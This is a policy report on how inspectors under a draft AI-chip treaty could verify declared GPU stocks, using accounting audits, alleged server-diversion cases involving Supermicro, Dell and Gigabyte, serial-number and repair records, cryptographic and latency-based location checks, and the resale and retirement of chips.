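Supermicro filed the late annual report in February 2025. BDO accepted the financial statements but not the company's internal controls, in which Supermicro admitted material weaknesses. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that a significant error could get into the accounts without anyone catching it in time.

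### Revenue recorded too early

Supermicro had been in trouble over its accounts before. In 2020 it paid $17.5 million to settle an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief. The SEC had accused it of recording revenue too early, in some cases for goods that were still in warehouses and had not reached the customer.

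An accounting fault of this kind would usually distort an inspector's count only briefly. Suppose a builder records the sale of 200 eight-GPU servers on 30 June and delivers them on 12 July. A country that declares its stock as of 30 June would correctly leave them out, so 1,600 GPUs in the builder's ledger would wrongly appear to be missing. The delivery papers would explain the discrepancy. By August the ledger would match the servers' location, although the company's June accounts would still be wrong.

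### How an auditor checks a sale

If a server builder reports selling 100 servers to a company in Malaysia for $30 million, its auditor checks whether the sale happened, whether the amount is right and whether the builder recorded it in the right quarter. The auditor can compare the order with the invoice, look for a delivery document, trace the payment to the bank and write to the customer for confirmation. If all of this evidence agrees, the builder was right to count the $30 million as revenue.

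The auditor also attends counts of the builder's stock, because unsold servers are the builder's assets. Once the customer has taken control of the servers, they are the customer's assets, and the builder's auditor normally has no reason to visit them. If the customer sends them to China a week later, the builder's revenue is still $30 million. The customer could answer the auditor's letter truthfully, because it ordered the servers and paid for them.

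American law requires auditors to look for illegal acts that would directly and materially change the figures in a company's accounts, and to respond if they come across other illegal acts. An export violation mostly affects the accounts indirectly, through possible fines or the loss of a customer, so an auditor is much less likely to look for one.

They also allow small errors. By a common rule of thumb, an error is material once it reaches about 0.5% to 1% of revenue. In late 2024 Supermicro expected sales of $5.5 billion to $6.1 billion for one quarter, or about $23 billion at an annual rate. Half a percent of that is roughly $116 million, enough to buy about 390 eight-GPU servers at $300,000 each. The company's accounts could therefore be accurate enough for investors and still be off by some 3,000 GPUs, nearly 200 times the number of H100s that the draft treaty would let a country leave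 off its register.

| | Servers are with the named recipient | Servers are somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue is correct | An ordinary sale | A real sale with a false destination |
| Revenue is in the wrong period | A June entry for a July delivery | Both faults at once |

A financial audit can help to tell the top row from the bottom, but an inspector checking a declaration needs to tell the left column from the right.

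### Company-1's $2.5 billion

The US indictment of March 2026 describes a case from the top right of the table. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of a server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. It doesn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with the company.

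Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed a firm in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. Company-1 took delivery elsewhere in Southeast Asia and then allegedly sent them on to buyers in China. Prosecutors also accuse the defendants and Company-1's executives of preparing false records that presented Company-1 as the end user.

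Supermicro's recorded revenue could have been accurate even if the prosecutors' account is true. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes the indictment, which says Company-1 placed orders, received servers and paid through banks in New York. On that account, an auditor who traced the payments would have found that a real customer made them. The alleged false information was about who would use the servers and where.

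The Justice Department says Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the value of the servers diverted, but the department specifically says that at least $510 million worth went to China, between late April and mid-May 2025. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that prosecutors believe most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers ended up there.

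At $300,000 to $540,000 per eight-GPU server, $510 million would buy about 7,600 to 13,600 GPUs, and $2.5 billion would buy about 37,000 to 67,000. An inspector could therefore overcount by tens of thousands of GPUs by treating the whole $2.5 billion as Chinese stock, or undercount by as many by including only the $510 million.

Company-1 could also have been hard to spot in published accounts. Its purchases averaged a little over $300 million a quarter, equal to about 5% of Supermicro's quarterly sales in late 2024 and well below the 10% threshold for disclosing a customer.

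Supermicro's compliance team, which checks that sales obey export rules, had better information than the accounts. As Company-1's orders grew, the team put shipments on hold and began auditing the customer. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and weaken the audits. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space. Inspectors from Supermicro, and later from the Commerce Department, were allegedly shown substitutes for equipment that had already left for China.

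Unlike the financial audit, these compliance audits checked whether the customer still had the servers. Their reported failure is a reason to improve them. Avellar and Grunewald still rate on-site inspections "High" for effectiveness, but recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment works in addition to checking serial numbers.

An inspector should therefore ask a server builder for both its sales ledger and its compliance files, including records of held orders and who released them. In the ledger, Company-1 would look like a good customer that paid its bills. If the indictment is accurate, the compliance files would show that people at the server builder had doubts about Company-1.

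### Who admits what

The American case had produced one guilty plea by the autumn of 2026.

| | Position in the American case |
|---|---|
| Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; released on a $5 million bond, with a trial date of 2 November 2026 |
| Chang | Had not appeared in court by October 2026; American authorities call him a fugitive |
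| Supermicro | Not charged; says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme |

Sun's counts include conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His guilty plea is the firmest evidence that a scheme existed. It doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did, and it isn't a court finding that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. In mid-November Mint still described the allegations as unproven in court.

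Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Supermicro says the defendants deceived it and broke its rules. It cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors opened an investigation. The company announced the outcome in August (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and several people lost their jobs (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*). Supermicro had broken export rules once before, over Iran, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*.

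Some shareholders don't accept this answer and have sued the company, alleging that it concealed how much it depended on illicit sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders* reports their claim that a former senior executive must have known, which the company denies. If the shareholders are right, Supermicro's reports misled investors about how safe its revenue was, even if the revenue figures were accurate.

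Separately, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November 2026 that it had been investigating Supermicro and other companies over possible false declarations about server purchases, and that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation. The ministry had asked the American authorities for help several times. Supermicro said it had been responsive, and that Megaspeed, another company under investigation, had never been its customer. Whoever is right, a government with police powers was dissatisfied with what a foreign server builder had given it in a criminal investigation.

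### The servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan

Taiwan's case is smaller, but the servers' route is clearer. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. One of the nine worked for Nvidia and two had worked for Supermicro. Eight face charges of forgery and breach of trust. The ninth faces separate charges of siphoning money from a distributor, which is probably why Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight defendants.

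The group allegedly produced papers stating that 130 servers would remain in Taiwan (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the prosecutors' account of what happened to the servers.

| Route | Servers | GPUs, at eight per server | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
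| Through Indonesia to China | 50 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Directly to China | 16 | 128 | 320 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 | 64 | 160 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | 448 | 1,120 |
| Total | 130 | 1,040 | 2,600 |

The Business Times puts the value of the 74 servers that reached China at nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. The total is far below what an auditor would call material in Supermicro's accounts. Yet each server has the computing power of about 20 H100s, so a single one would cross the draft treaty's threshold of 16.

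Nvidia had a check that should have caught the scheme. Prosecutors say staff must visit any client buying more than eight high-end servers. But they call an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its own cooperation. The charges are unproven, and Sun's guilty plea in New York has no bearing on them.

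A comparison of documents could have exposed part of the scheme. The papers for the sale said that the servers would stay in Taiwan, but the 56 that customs officers stopped had been declared for export to Japan. Anyone who had both sets of papers could have seen that they disagreed. A financial auditor would have had little reason to compare them, since the sale was worth the same in either country. (The alleged siphoning of money from the distributor is different, because missing money is something a financial audit may well catch.)

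The case also shows that a false destination can make the wrong country's declaration look incomplete. If a ledger placed all 130 servers in Taiwan, Taiwan's declaration would look 74 servers short, and inspectors would see no sign that China's was incomplete. If Taiwan weren't part of the agreement, it might not be asked for a declaration, and the 592 GPUs in China would then never show up as a discrepancy.

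### Reasoning backwards from a late filing

Good accounts don't prove that a company's recorded destinations are right. Bad accounts are evidence that the destinations are wrong only to the extent that they are more common among companies that record destinations wrongly.

Suppose 4 of 20 server builders have many false destinations in their records. If auditors resign from a quarter of those 4 and a quarter of the other 16, five builders lose their auditors, and one of the five has many false destinations. The chance that a builder whose auditor has resigned has many false destinations is then one in five, the same as for any builder. If auditors instead resign from half of the 4 and an eighth of the 16, four builders lose their auditors, two of them from each group, and the chance rises to one in two.

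The first version would be about right if auditors objected only to how a company recorded its revenue, but EY left Supermicro because it no longer trusted what managers told it. An inspector also has to rely on managers to explain a missing server or hand over a complete ledger, so this kind of resignation justifies some extra suspicion. A late filing on its own justifies less, because a company can file late when it is testing its controls or when a new auditor needs time.

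How much a material weakness matters to an inspector depends on the details. If too many employees can alter entries in the computer system that holds both invoices and delivery addresses, the inspector should worry about the addresses too. A weakness in estimating the value of old stock would hardly matter.

The dates in the Supermicro case are another reason not to rely on the state of a company's accounts. Prosecutors say Company-1 was already buying servers in the autumn of 2024, while the special committee was at work. The committee cleared a board that included Liaw. If the charges against him are true, nine million documents and 68 interviews did not reveal the scheme. The weeks in which $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China began about two months after Supermicro filed its overdue report. By then, a new auditor had approved the accounts and the company's filings were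 up to date.

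## Can individual chips be followed by serial number, warranty and repair?

Company-1's orders were apparently genuine, but the destination on its papers was allegedly false. A serial number is harder to explain away because it identifies one machine. If that machine turns up in another country, anyone with the maker's records can look up who bought it. Journalists have used serial numbers this way to trace Nvidia-based equipment found in Shanghai.

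### The numbers on a server

Server builders give every server a serial number, which Dell calls a service tag. The number is on a label on the case and usually stored in the server's software, so staff can read it over the network. The GPU boards inside also have serial numbers. Each of Nvidia's recent accelerators also has a secret cryptographic key built into the chip, which it can use to prove which chip it is without revealing the key.

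| Identifier | What it identifies | Who is likely to have a record | What makes the record wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server serial number or service tag | The finished server | The server builder and the owner | Someone moves the GPUs to another server, or moves the label |
| Board serial number | One GPU board | Nvidia and the server builder | A repair replaces the board, or someone forges the label |
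| Cryptographic identity | One chip | Nvidia | Nobody has linked the key to a sale |

The build record links a board's serial number to the key in its chip. Nvidia is best placed to match the two, but an inspector would have to ask whether it keeps a list of these matches for every sale.

Ordinary repairs can break these links, so a mismatch between a GPU and its records is not necessarily a sign of cheating. Suppose Dell sells a server with eight GPUs and one of them fails. A technician fits a replacement and sends the faulty GPU away for repair. Dell can update its records if it does the work itself, but if an independent workshop does it, Dell's records will still list the old GPU, and an inspector who opens the server will find a serial number that doesn't match. The repaired GPU may meanwhile go into another customer's server in another country.

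A dishonest owner could leave the server's case in Singapore and send all eight GPUs to China. The service tag would still match Dell's records, so an inspector should also check the GPUs' own identifiers.

Repairs to some newer machines can change several serial numbers at once. In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had chosen a GB300 layout in which individual GPUs can't be replaced. If so, one faulty GPU can require replacing the whole board, and the records for every GPU on the old board then need correcting.

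### Dell's 22 servers

Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was then an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, bought 22 servers from Dell containing Nvidia's H800 chips. Business Today, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that the servers ended up with the Chinese company Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing.

Bloomberg found the servers in documents submitted to the Chinese authorities, then checked their serial numbers with a source familiar with Dell's sale to Aperia. Dell's sales ledger alone would have suggested that the servers were in Singapore. The Chinese documents placed them with a Shanghai company but didn't show that Aperia had bought them.

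At the usual eight GPUs per server, 22 servers hold 176 GPUs. That is 11 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, since an H800 has the same peak 8-bit rate as an H100. The match between the two records is good evidence of the servers' first buyer and a later holder, although it depends partly on an unnamed source. It doesn't explain how the servers got to Shanghai Longteng, and Bloomberg could not establish whether Alice Huang was personally involved. (Washington restricted H800 exports to China in 2023, so the date of the move matters for export law. It matters less for a baseline declaration, which should include the servers even if they arrived legally.)

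Dell says it stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about unauthorised diversion. Singapore's police arrested Aperia's chief executive that month and accused him of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. Nvidia has said Aperia was no longer an active customer by the time of the arrest.

The criminal case expanded in July 2026, when Singapore charged four companies, including three from the Aperia group, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Police allege that three people conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to falsely present the group as the end user of servers from Dell, Supermicro and ASUS. Published accounts don't make clear whether the charges cover the 22 servers in Shanghai.

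TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI servers used in Singapore allegedly using banned AI GPUs* says the investigation followed an anonymous tip-off, so serial numbers don't seem to have started it. The article also relays a report that Nvidia asked Dell and Supermicro in December 2024 to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Dell's ledger could show that Aperia was the buyer, but someone first had to look for the machines.

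### A rack in a public warranty database

A bank filing revealed the 72-GPU Blackwell rack that Gigabyte had shipped to Malaysia. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack as collateral when it borrowed 96 million yuan, and the filing included the serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database, which showed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72 rack.

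It didn't identify the buyer. Bloomberg sent the number to Gigabyte, which cited company policy in refusing to disclose when it had sold the rack or to whom. Three days after the story appeared, Gigabyte said it had traced the equipment to its Malaysian customer. The Straits Times reported in *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* that Gigabyte believed it had made further small shipments to the same customer.

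An inspector with access to Gigabyte's records could have traced the serial number to the customer, and then the customer to those later shipments. The company said it didn't know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

Another company at the same data center, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips. Their model names had a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers, which made the servers harder to trace. At eight GPUs each, they would contain 256 GPUs, more than three times as many as the rack.

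Loan filings are an unusually good source because a borrower wants the lender to be able to identify the equipment. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of financing by companies linked to Alice Huang. But these records cover only equipment used to raise money, so a government that paid for a secret cluster from its own budget would have no reason to create them.

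### What a repair request gives away

A vendor can often start a warranty from the date of sale or shipment, without hearing from the end user. The record may then contain no location except the original delivery address. If the end user registers the equipment, the vendor may also get a name, a contact and the address of the data center. A company with smuggled servers would probably leave them unregistered or give a false address.

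A repair request can reveal more because it comes later. The customer normally gives the serial number, describes the fault and asks for a part or a technician. If a technician goes to the data center, the vendor has a dated record of where the server was. If the customer ships the part to a service center, the vendor may learn only the address of an office or a freight company.

Warranty and repair requests also give an inspector only partial information, because a server that never breaks may generate none and owners have less reason to contact the vendor after the warranty expires.

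When Dell stopped supporting Aperia, Aperia lost Dell's help, but Dell may also have lost support requests that could have shown where the servers were. An agreement could call for vendors to record the details of a suspicious request and pass them to the authorities before refusing the repair.

Jensen Huang told American lawmakers in May 2025 that nobody would risk diverting Nvidia's systems because they would lose access to its parts and repairs, The Business Times reports. Losing that support would matter, but the prospect evidently didn't stop everyone. Shanghai Innovation Bank accepted the Gigabyte rack as collateral, and a finance-leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency provided 90 million yuan to Shanghai Kezhan, which described a GB200 server in its documents. Lenders would be less willing to accept such machines as security if they expected the first fault to make the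 machines worthless.

Independent workshops in China also repair Nvidia accelerators. They can take parts from broken machines or buy them from traders, and they have no reason to send the serial numbers to Nvidia. The workshops' own records would help inspectors, but China would have to give the inspectors access.

### Forty-five replacements a year

The amount of repair evidence depends on how often GPUs need replacing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 Nvidia A100s over 895 days and 608 Nvidia H100s over 146 days at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Staff replaced four of the A100s and two of the H100s.

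The GPUs ran for a combined 11.7 million hours, or about 1,336 years. Six replacements in 1,336 GPU-years is 0.45% a year, the rate Avellar and Grunewald quote. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 hidden GPUs would replace about 45 a year.

| Hidden GPUs | Expected replacements | If the maker sees one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | One in 13 years | One in 131 years |
| 176 | One in 15 months | One in 13 years |
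| 10,000 | 45 a year | 4 or 5 a year |
| 100,000 | 450 a year | 45 a year |

Seventeen H100s, just over the draft treaty's threshold, would probably be obsolete before any of them needed replacing. Warranty and repair records are therefore a realistic way to find a hidden stock only if it is large and its owner uses the maker's repair service.

Six replacements are also too few to give a precise rate. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 0.16% to 1% a year, or 16 to 98 replacements a year for 10,000 GPUs. The rate was about 0.36% for the A100 and 0.8% for the H100, but the H100 figure comes from just two replacements in under five months.

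The system was also fairly lightly loaded, with its A100s averaging 51% utilisation and its H100s 41%. A company training AI models around the clock might wear its GPUs out faster. New equipment can also fail early. Cui and colleagues found that most of the serious memory errors in a wider group of 848 GPUs from the A100's generation occurred during testing. Those errors came from at most six GPUs, which staff probably replaced afterwards. A hidden data center might therefore need unusually many replacements in its first few months.

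Published failure rates can be much higher than replacement rates, because most faults don't require a new GPU. The H100s had 24 memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct, or about 10 a year per 100 GPUs, which is 12 times their replacement rate. The A100s had about three a year per 100 GPUs, more than eight times their replacement rate. Staff could clear most of these errors by resetting the GPU or restarting the server. Anyone who counted each error as a repair request would greatly overestimate how often the owner of a hidden cluster contacts the vendor.

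A failed GPU also may not lead to a replacement request, because the owner may have spares. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system needs about 5% extra capacity to keep important jobs running while some GPUs are out of service, which is about 500 GPUs for a cluster of 10,000. An owner who kept 500 spares could replace 45 GPUs a year for 11 years without requesting any more.

Repair requests are better evidence that a hidden stock exists than of how large it is. Suppose Nvidia received 45 requests in a year from a country that had declared no accelerators. If every failure led to a request, 45 requests would correspond to about 10,000 GPUs, but the uncertainty in the replacement rate alone would allow anything from 5,000 to 27,000. If the owners did most repairs themselves, the stock could be larger still. The inspectors would still have 45 serial numbers, each of which could lead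 them to a sale.

### Asking for the chip back

Inspectors can check a GPU before it breaks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, the American export licensing agency, pick serial numbers at random and ask the registered owners to send in those chips. Owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check the chips and return them. If a chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate or visit the site.

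They rate this method "High" for effectiveness, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. It replaces an old delivery record with evidence of where the chip was in the last day or two. For example, BIS could have asked Aperia for a few of its H800s without knowing anything about Shanghai.

The deadline is important, but a smuggler might still bring one GPU back in time, since a direct flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. A request for 50 GPUs at once would be harder to meet than a request for one.

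The owner could also send a different GPU with a false label. Staff would therefore need training and equipment to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number, as well as secure storage for the chips. To limit the cost, BIS could begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that honest owners would hardly notice the extra work, because data centers already have procedures for replacing faulty GPUs. An owner of 2,000 GPUs would replace about nine a year anyway, and BIS could lend spares while it inspected the requested chips. This argument is stronger for an H100 server, where a technician can remove a single GPU, than for a GB300 rack. If the GB300's layout rules out replacing individual GPUs, the owner would have to remove a whole board.

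Return requests also depend on a register of chips and their current owners. If Aperia had truthfully reported selling its servers, BIS would have to send the request to the new owner, and that owner's government might have to enforce it. BIS can't request a GPU whose serial number is missing from the register. An international agreement would need a similar power, probably with a neutral place to deliver the chips, since China is unlikely to want its companies to send them to an American embassy.

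### Making a chip prove which chip it is

A cryptographic check can detect false labels. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. The inspector then checks the signature against information from Nvidia. Replaying an earlier answer fails because the random number changes every time.

The signature proves that it came from a genuine, working chip with that key. Checking for one would have exposed the non-working replica servers that inspectors were allegedly shown in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors look at serial numbers first, because that is quick, and then use cryptographic checks to confirm that the chips are genuine.

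The check doesn't prove that the chip is in the rack in front of the inspector. A fake server could pass the question over the internet to a real GPU in China and display the answer. Inspectors could prevent this by cutting the server's outside connections before the test. They would also need Nvidia to tell them which sale the key belongs to, because the check shows only that the chip is genuine.

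### Measuring distance by delay

The time a chip takes to answer a question can give its approximate location. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the question and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre. Another computer in Singapore can't answer for the chip because it doesn't have the key needed to sign the answer.

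The test is less reliable if the time limit is loose. If the operator allows 50 milliseconds because ordinary internet connections in the region are slow, a smuggler with a fast private line from Shanghai might pass. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements. They recommend placing many landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

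The chip software is estimated to cost less than $1 million to develop, and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tried a basic version on H100s. But the method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't locate one that is in a box or at a site kept offline.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia now promotes a related idea to customers outside the United States, and is about to require it of some of them. Its Fleet Intelligence software helps data centers monitor their GPUs and can report the GPUs' location. The software was optional when Nvidia described it in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia said the software had no "kill switch" for disabling a GPU remotely, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*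 (2025) reported. The company made the service generally available for free in May 2026 (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026).

On 30 November 2026, with Huang about to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for some customers. News reports differ on which customers. The New York Times investigation, carried in The Business Times, refers to chip buyers outside the United States. Bloomberg's report, carried in the same paper as *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, says the rule applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Other reports also describe this narrower rule, which would not obviously cover a foreign university, government laboratory or manufacturer that runs its own GPUs.

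Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that customers would use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the new rule or what penalties it will impose.

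Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is roughly 1.4% of the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and an even smaller share of the total a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes that the software also gives only an approximate location. That may be enough to tell whether a GPU is in Malaysia or China, but inspectors who wanted to visit it would still need its owner to tell them which building it is in.

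Nvidia has resisted proposals to build tracking devices into its hardware, though a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on exported chips. For now, Nvidia depends on the customer to install the software and keep it running, so a smuggler can leave it off. A missing report helps an inspector only if Nvidia or BIS already has the GPU on a list and expects a report from it.

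Even then, the inspector would have to find out why it had stopped. The GPU might be running in Shanghai, but it might also be in a cupboard waiting for repair, or its owner might have sold or scrapped it.

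## What happens to the count when chips are resold, scrapped or retired?

When an owner resells or scraps a GPU, the original seller's sales records don't change. Adding up past sales therefore gives the number of chips ever sold, which is higher than the number in use because some have broken, gone into storage or been shredded.

Public estimates often ignore the difference between chips sold and chips still in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calls its sales total "global AI compute capacity", although Epoch AI explains elsewhere that it doesn't model retirements or failures. It also starts counting Nvidia's chips in 2022, because it assumes a chip typically lasts three to six years, so it misses any A100 from 2020 or 2021 that still works. These errors are probably modest for the world total so far, since chipmakers sold more than half of it in 2025, but they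 will grow as those chips age.

Estimating retirements is guesswork even for a single company. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022. Epoch AI assumes that the company retired about half of them during 2023 and will retire none of its capacity in 2026.

### Where used chips go

A chip can leave its first rack in several ways. Practice varies between companies, but an inspector could expect to find these records.

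| Route | Likely record | Does the maker see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Redeployment inside the company | A transfer entry in the asset register | Only through its own monitoring or repair service |
| Resale through a broker | Invoices, and perhaps a test report with serial numbers | Usually not, unless the new owner asks for support |
| Lease return or repossession | The leasing company's return list or the lender's list of collateral | Usually not, unless it financed the purchase |
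| Removal for parts | The workshop's stock list | Only if a part comes back for repair |
| Destruction | A disposal firm's certificate, addressed to the owner | Usually not |

Redeployment is the simplest case, because a chip that is put to a new use in the same country remains part of that country's stock. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes Nvidia's argument that chips move from training new models to running finished ones, and later to general scientific computing.

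Resale can move a large stock at once. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used GPUs and reported requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of them (Compute Exchange, 2026). That autumn a reseller offered 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million (Tom's Hardware, *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*). Those chips equal about 3,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 190 times the draft treaty's threshold. The listing ended without a confirmed sale (Mint, *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*), so an inspector who had seen it still wouldn't know whether the chips had moved.

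A leasing company usually owns its chips throughout the lease, so their return changes their location but not their owner. A lender that repossesses a rack, by contrast, may take ownership and leave it running where it is. Removal for parts is easy to misread, because a company can truthfully report that it has scrapped a server while the server's eight GPUs are running in another machine.

### Who is liable after a resale

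American export law still covers a used chip. Avellar and Grunewald quote the principle that "the law follows the goods", which makes foreign companies liable for illegal resales too. Nvidia and the server builders are liable only if they knew that a reseller meant to divert the chips. But they can't protect themselves by avoiding information, because a seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs.

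Suppose a cloud company in Singapore buys 100 H100 servers. Two years later it sells 40 of them to a broker in Jakarta, who sells them illegally to a company in Shenzhen. The broker is liable. The cloud company may be too, if it knew of the plan or ignored warning signs, but the server builder probably isn't. BIS can fine the broker on its own authority, whereas a criminal case needs an indictment and probably an extradition. Investigators would also need the broker's files, and probably Indonesia's help to get them.

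Chips become harder to trace from the second sale onward because the sellers change. The first seller was a server builder with a sales department, a compliance team and export papers to file. The second is a cloud company getting rid of old equipment, and the third is a small broker. The buyer in Shenzhen also has little reason to contact the maker, since Nvidia has warned that it will not service or support diverted systems, as Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

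American record-keeping rules generally don't require inventory logs, and licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. In the example, the American files would still show 100 servers in Singapore when only 60 were left. Data Center Validated End Users, a class of data center operators that BIS approves in advance, are an exception. They must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so an honest operator's reports would reveal the missing 40 servers within about six months. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require inventory records more widely.

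### Written off but still running

Companies depreciate equipment, meaning they spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. By 2023 the three largest cloud companies had all settled on six years for their servers, according to SiliconANGLE. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020. On a six-year schedule, its book value falls by about $33,000 a year and reaches zero by 2026.

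A chip that has been fully depreciated may still be running. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that lasts into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. A state that compiled its register from company balance sheets could leave out chips that still have three years of paid work left.

Investors have argued heatedly over whether six years is realistic. Fortune (2025) reports that Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton CITP argued in December 2025 that there were too few buyers for so many old chips. Hourly H100 rents had fallen from over $8 to about $2.10, and he expected that running an H100 could eventually cost more than its work was worth.

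Prices then recovered. In September 2026, four years after its release, an H100 was still worth more than half its original price, and an A100 about a quarter, according to Silicon Data figures in the Russian article *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026). If the chips had depreciated evenly over six years, the H100 would have kept only a third of its price after four years, and the earliest A100s would have been worth nothing. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an investment firm's finding that H100 rents had also risen, by 35% since January, and that A100 rents were up too.

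Some of these sources have a financial interest in the answer. Silicon Data's founder also runs Compute Exchange, which now also brokers used GPUs, and CoreWeave rents out older GPUs. But the resale prices, rents and contracts all agree, and Kshirsagar's forecast looks wrong for 2026. It could still come true if the shortage of new chips ends.

### How long the hardware lasts

Pessimists often say that AI GPUs physically last "three years at most". In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces this figure to an anonymous Google architect, apparently speaking in a paid interview for investors. Goedecke counters it with a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server.

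Better data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) explains how researchers reconstructed the life of each GPU from serial numbers in inventory scans and failure logs. *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that, of 19,319 GPUs, 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the computer and 3,093 by a serious memory error. In total, about 22% of the GPUs failed in just under seven years, or about 3.5% a year if every GPU stayed in the machine the whole time.

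Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Goedecke reports that even within the coolest cages, six-year survival ranged from just over 60% in the worst positions to over 90% in the best. Those figures imply annual losses of roughly 8% and 2%.

Meta's study of training its Llama model found a higher rate, with 9% of GPUs failing per year, SpaceDaily reports. The Titan and Meta figures count failures, not replacements, which ran at only 0.45% a year at the Illinois computing center.

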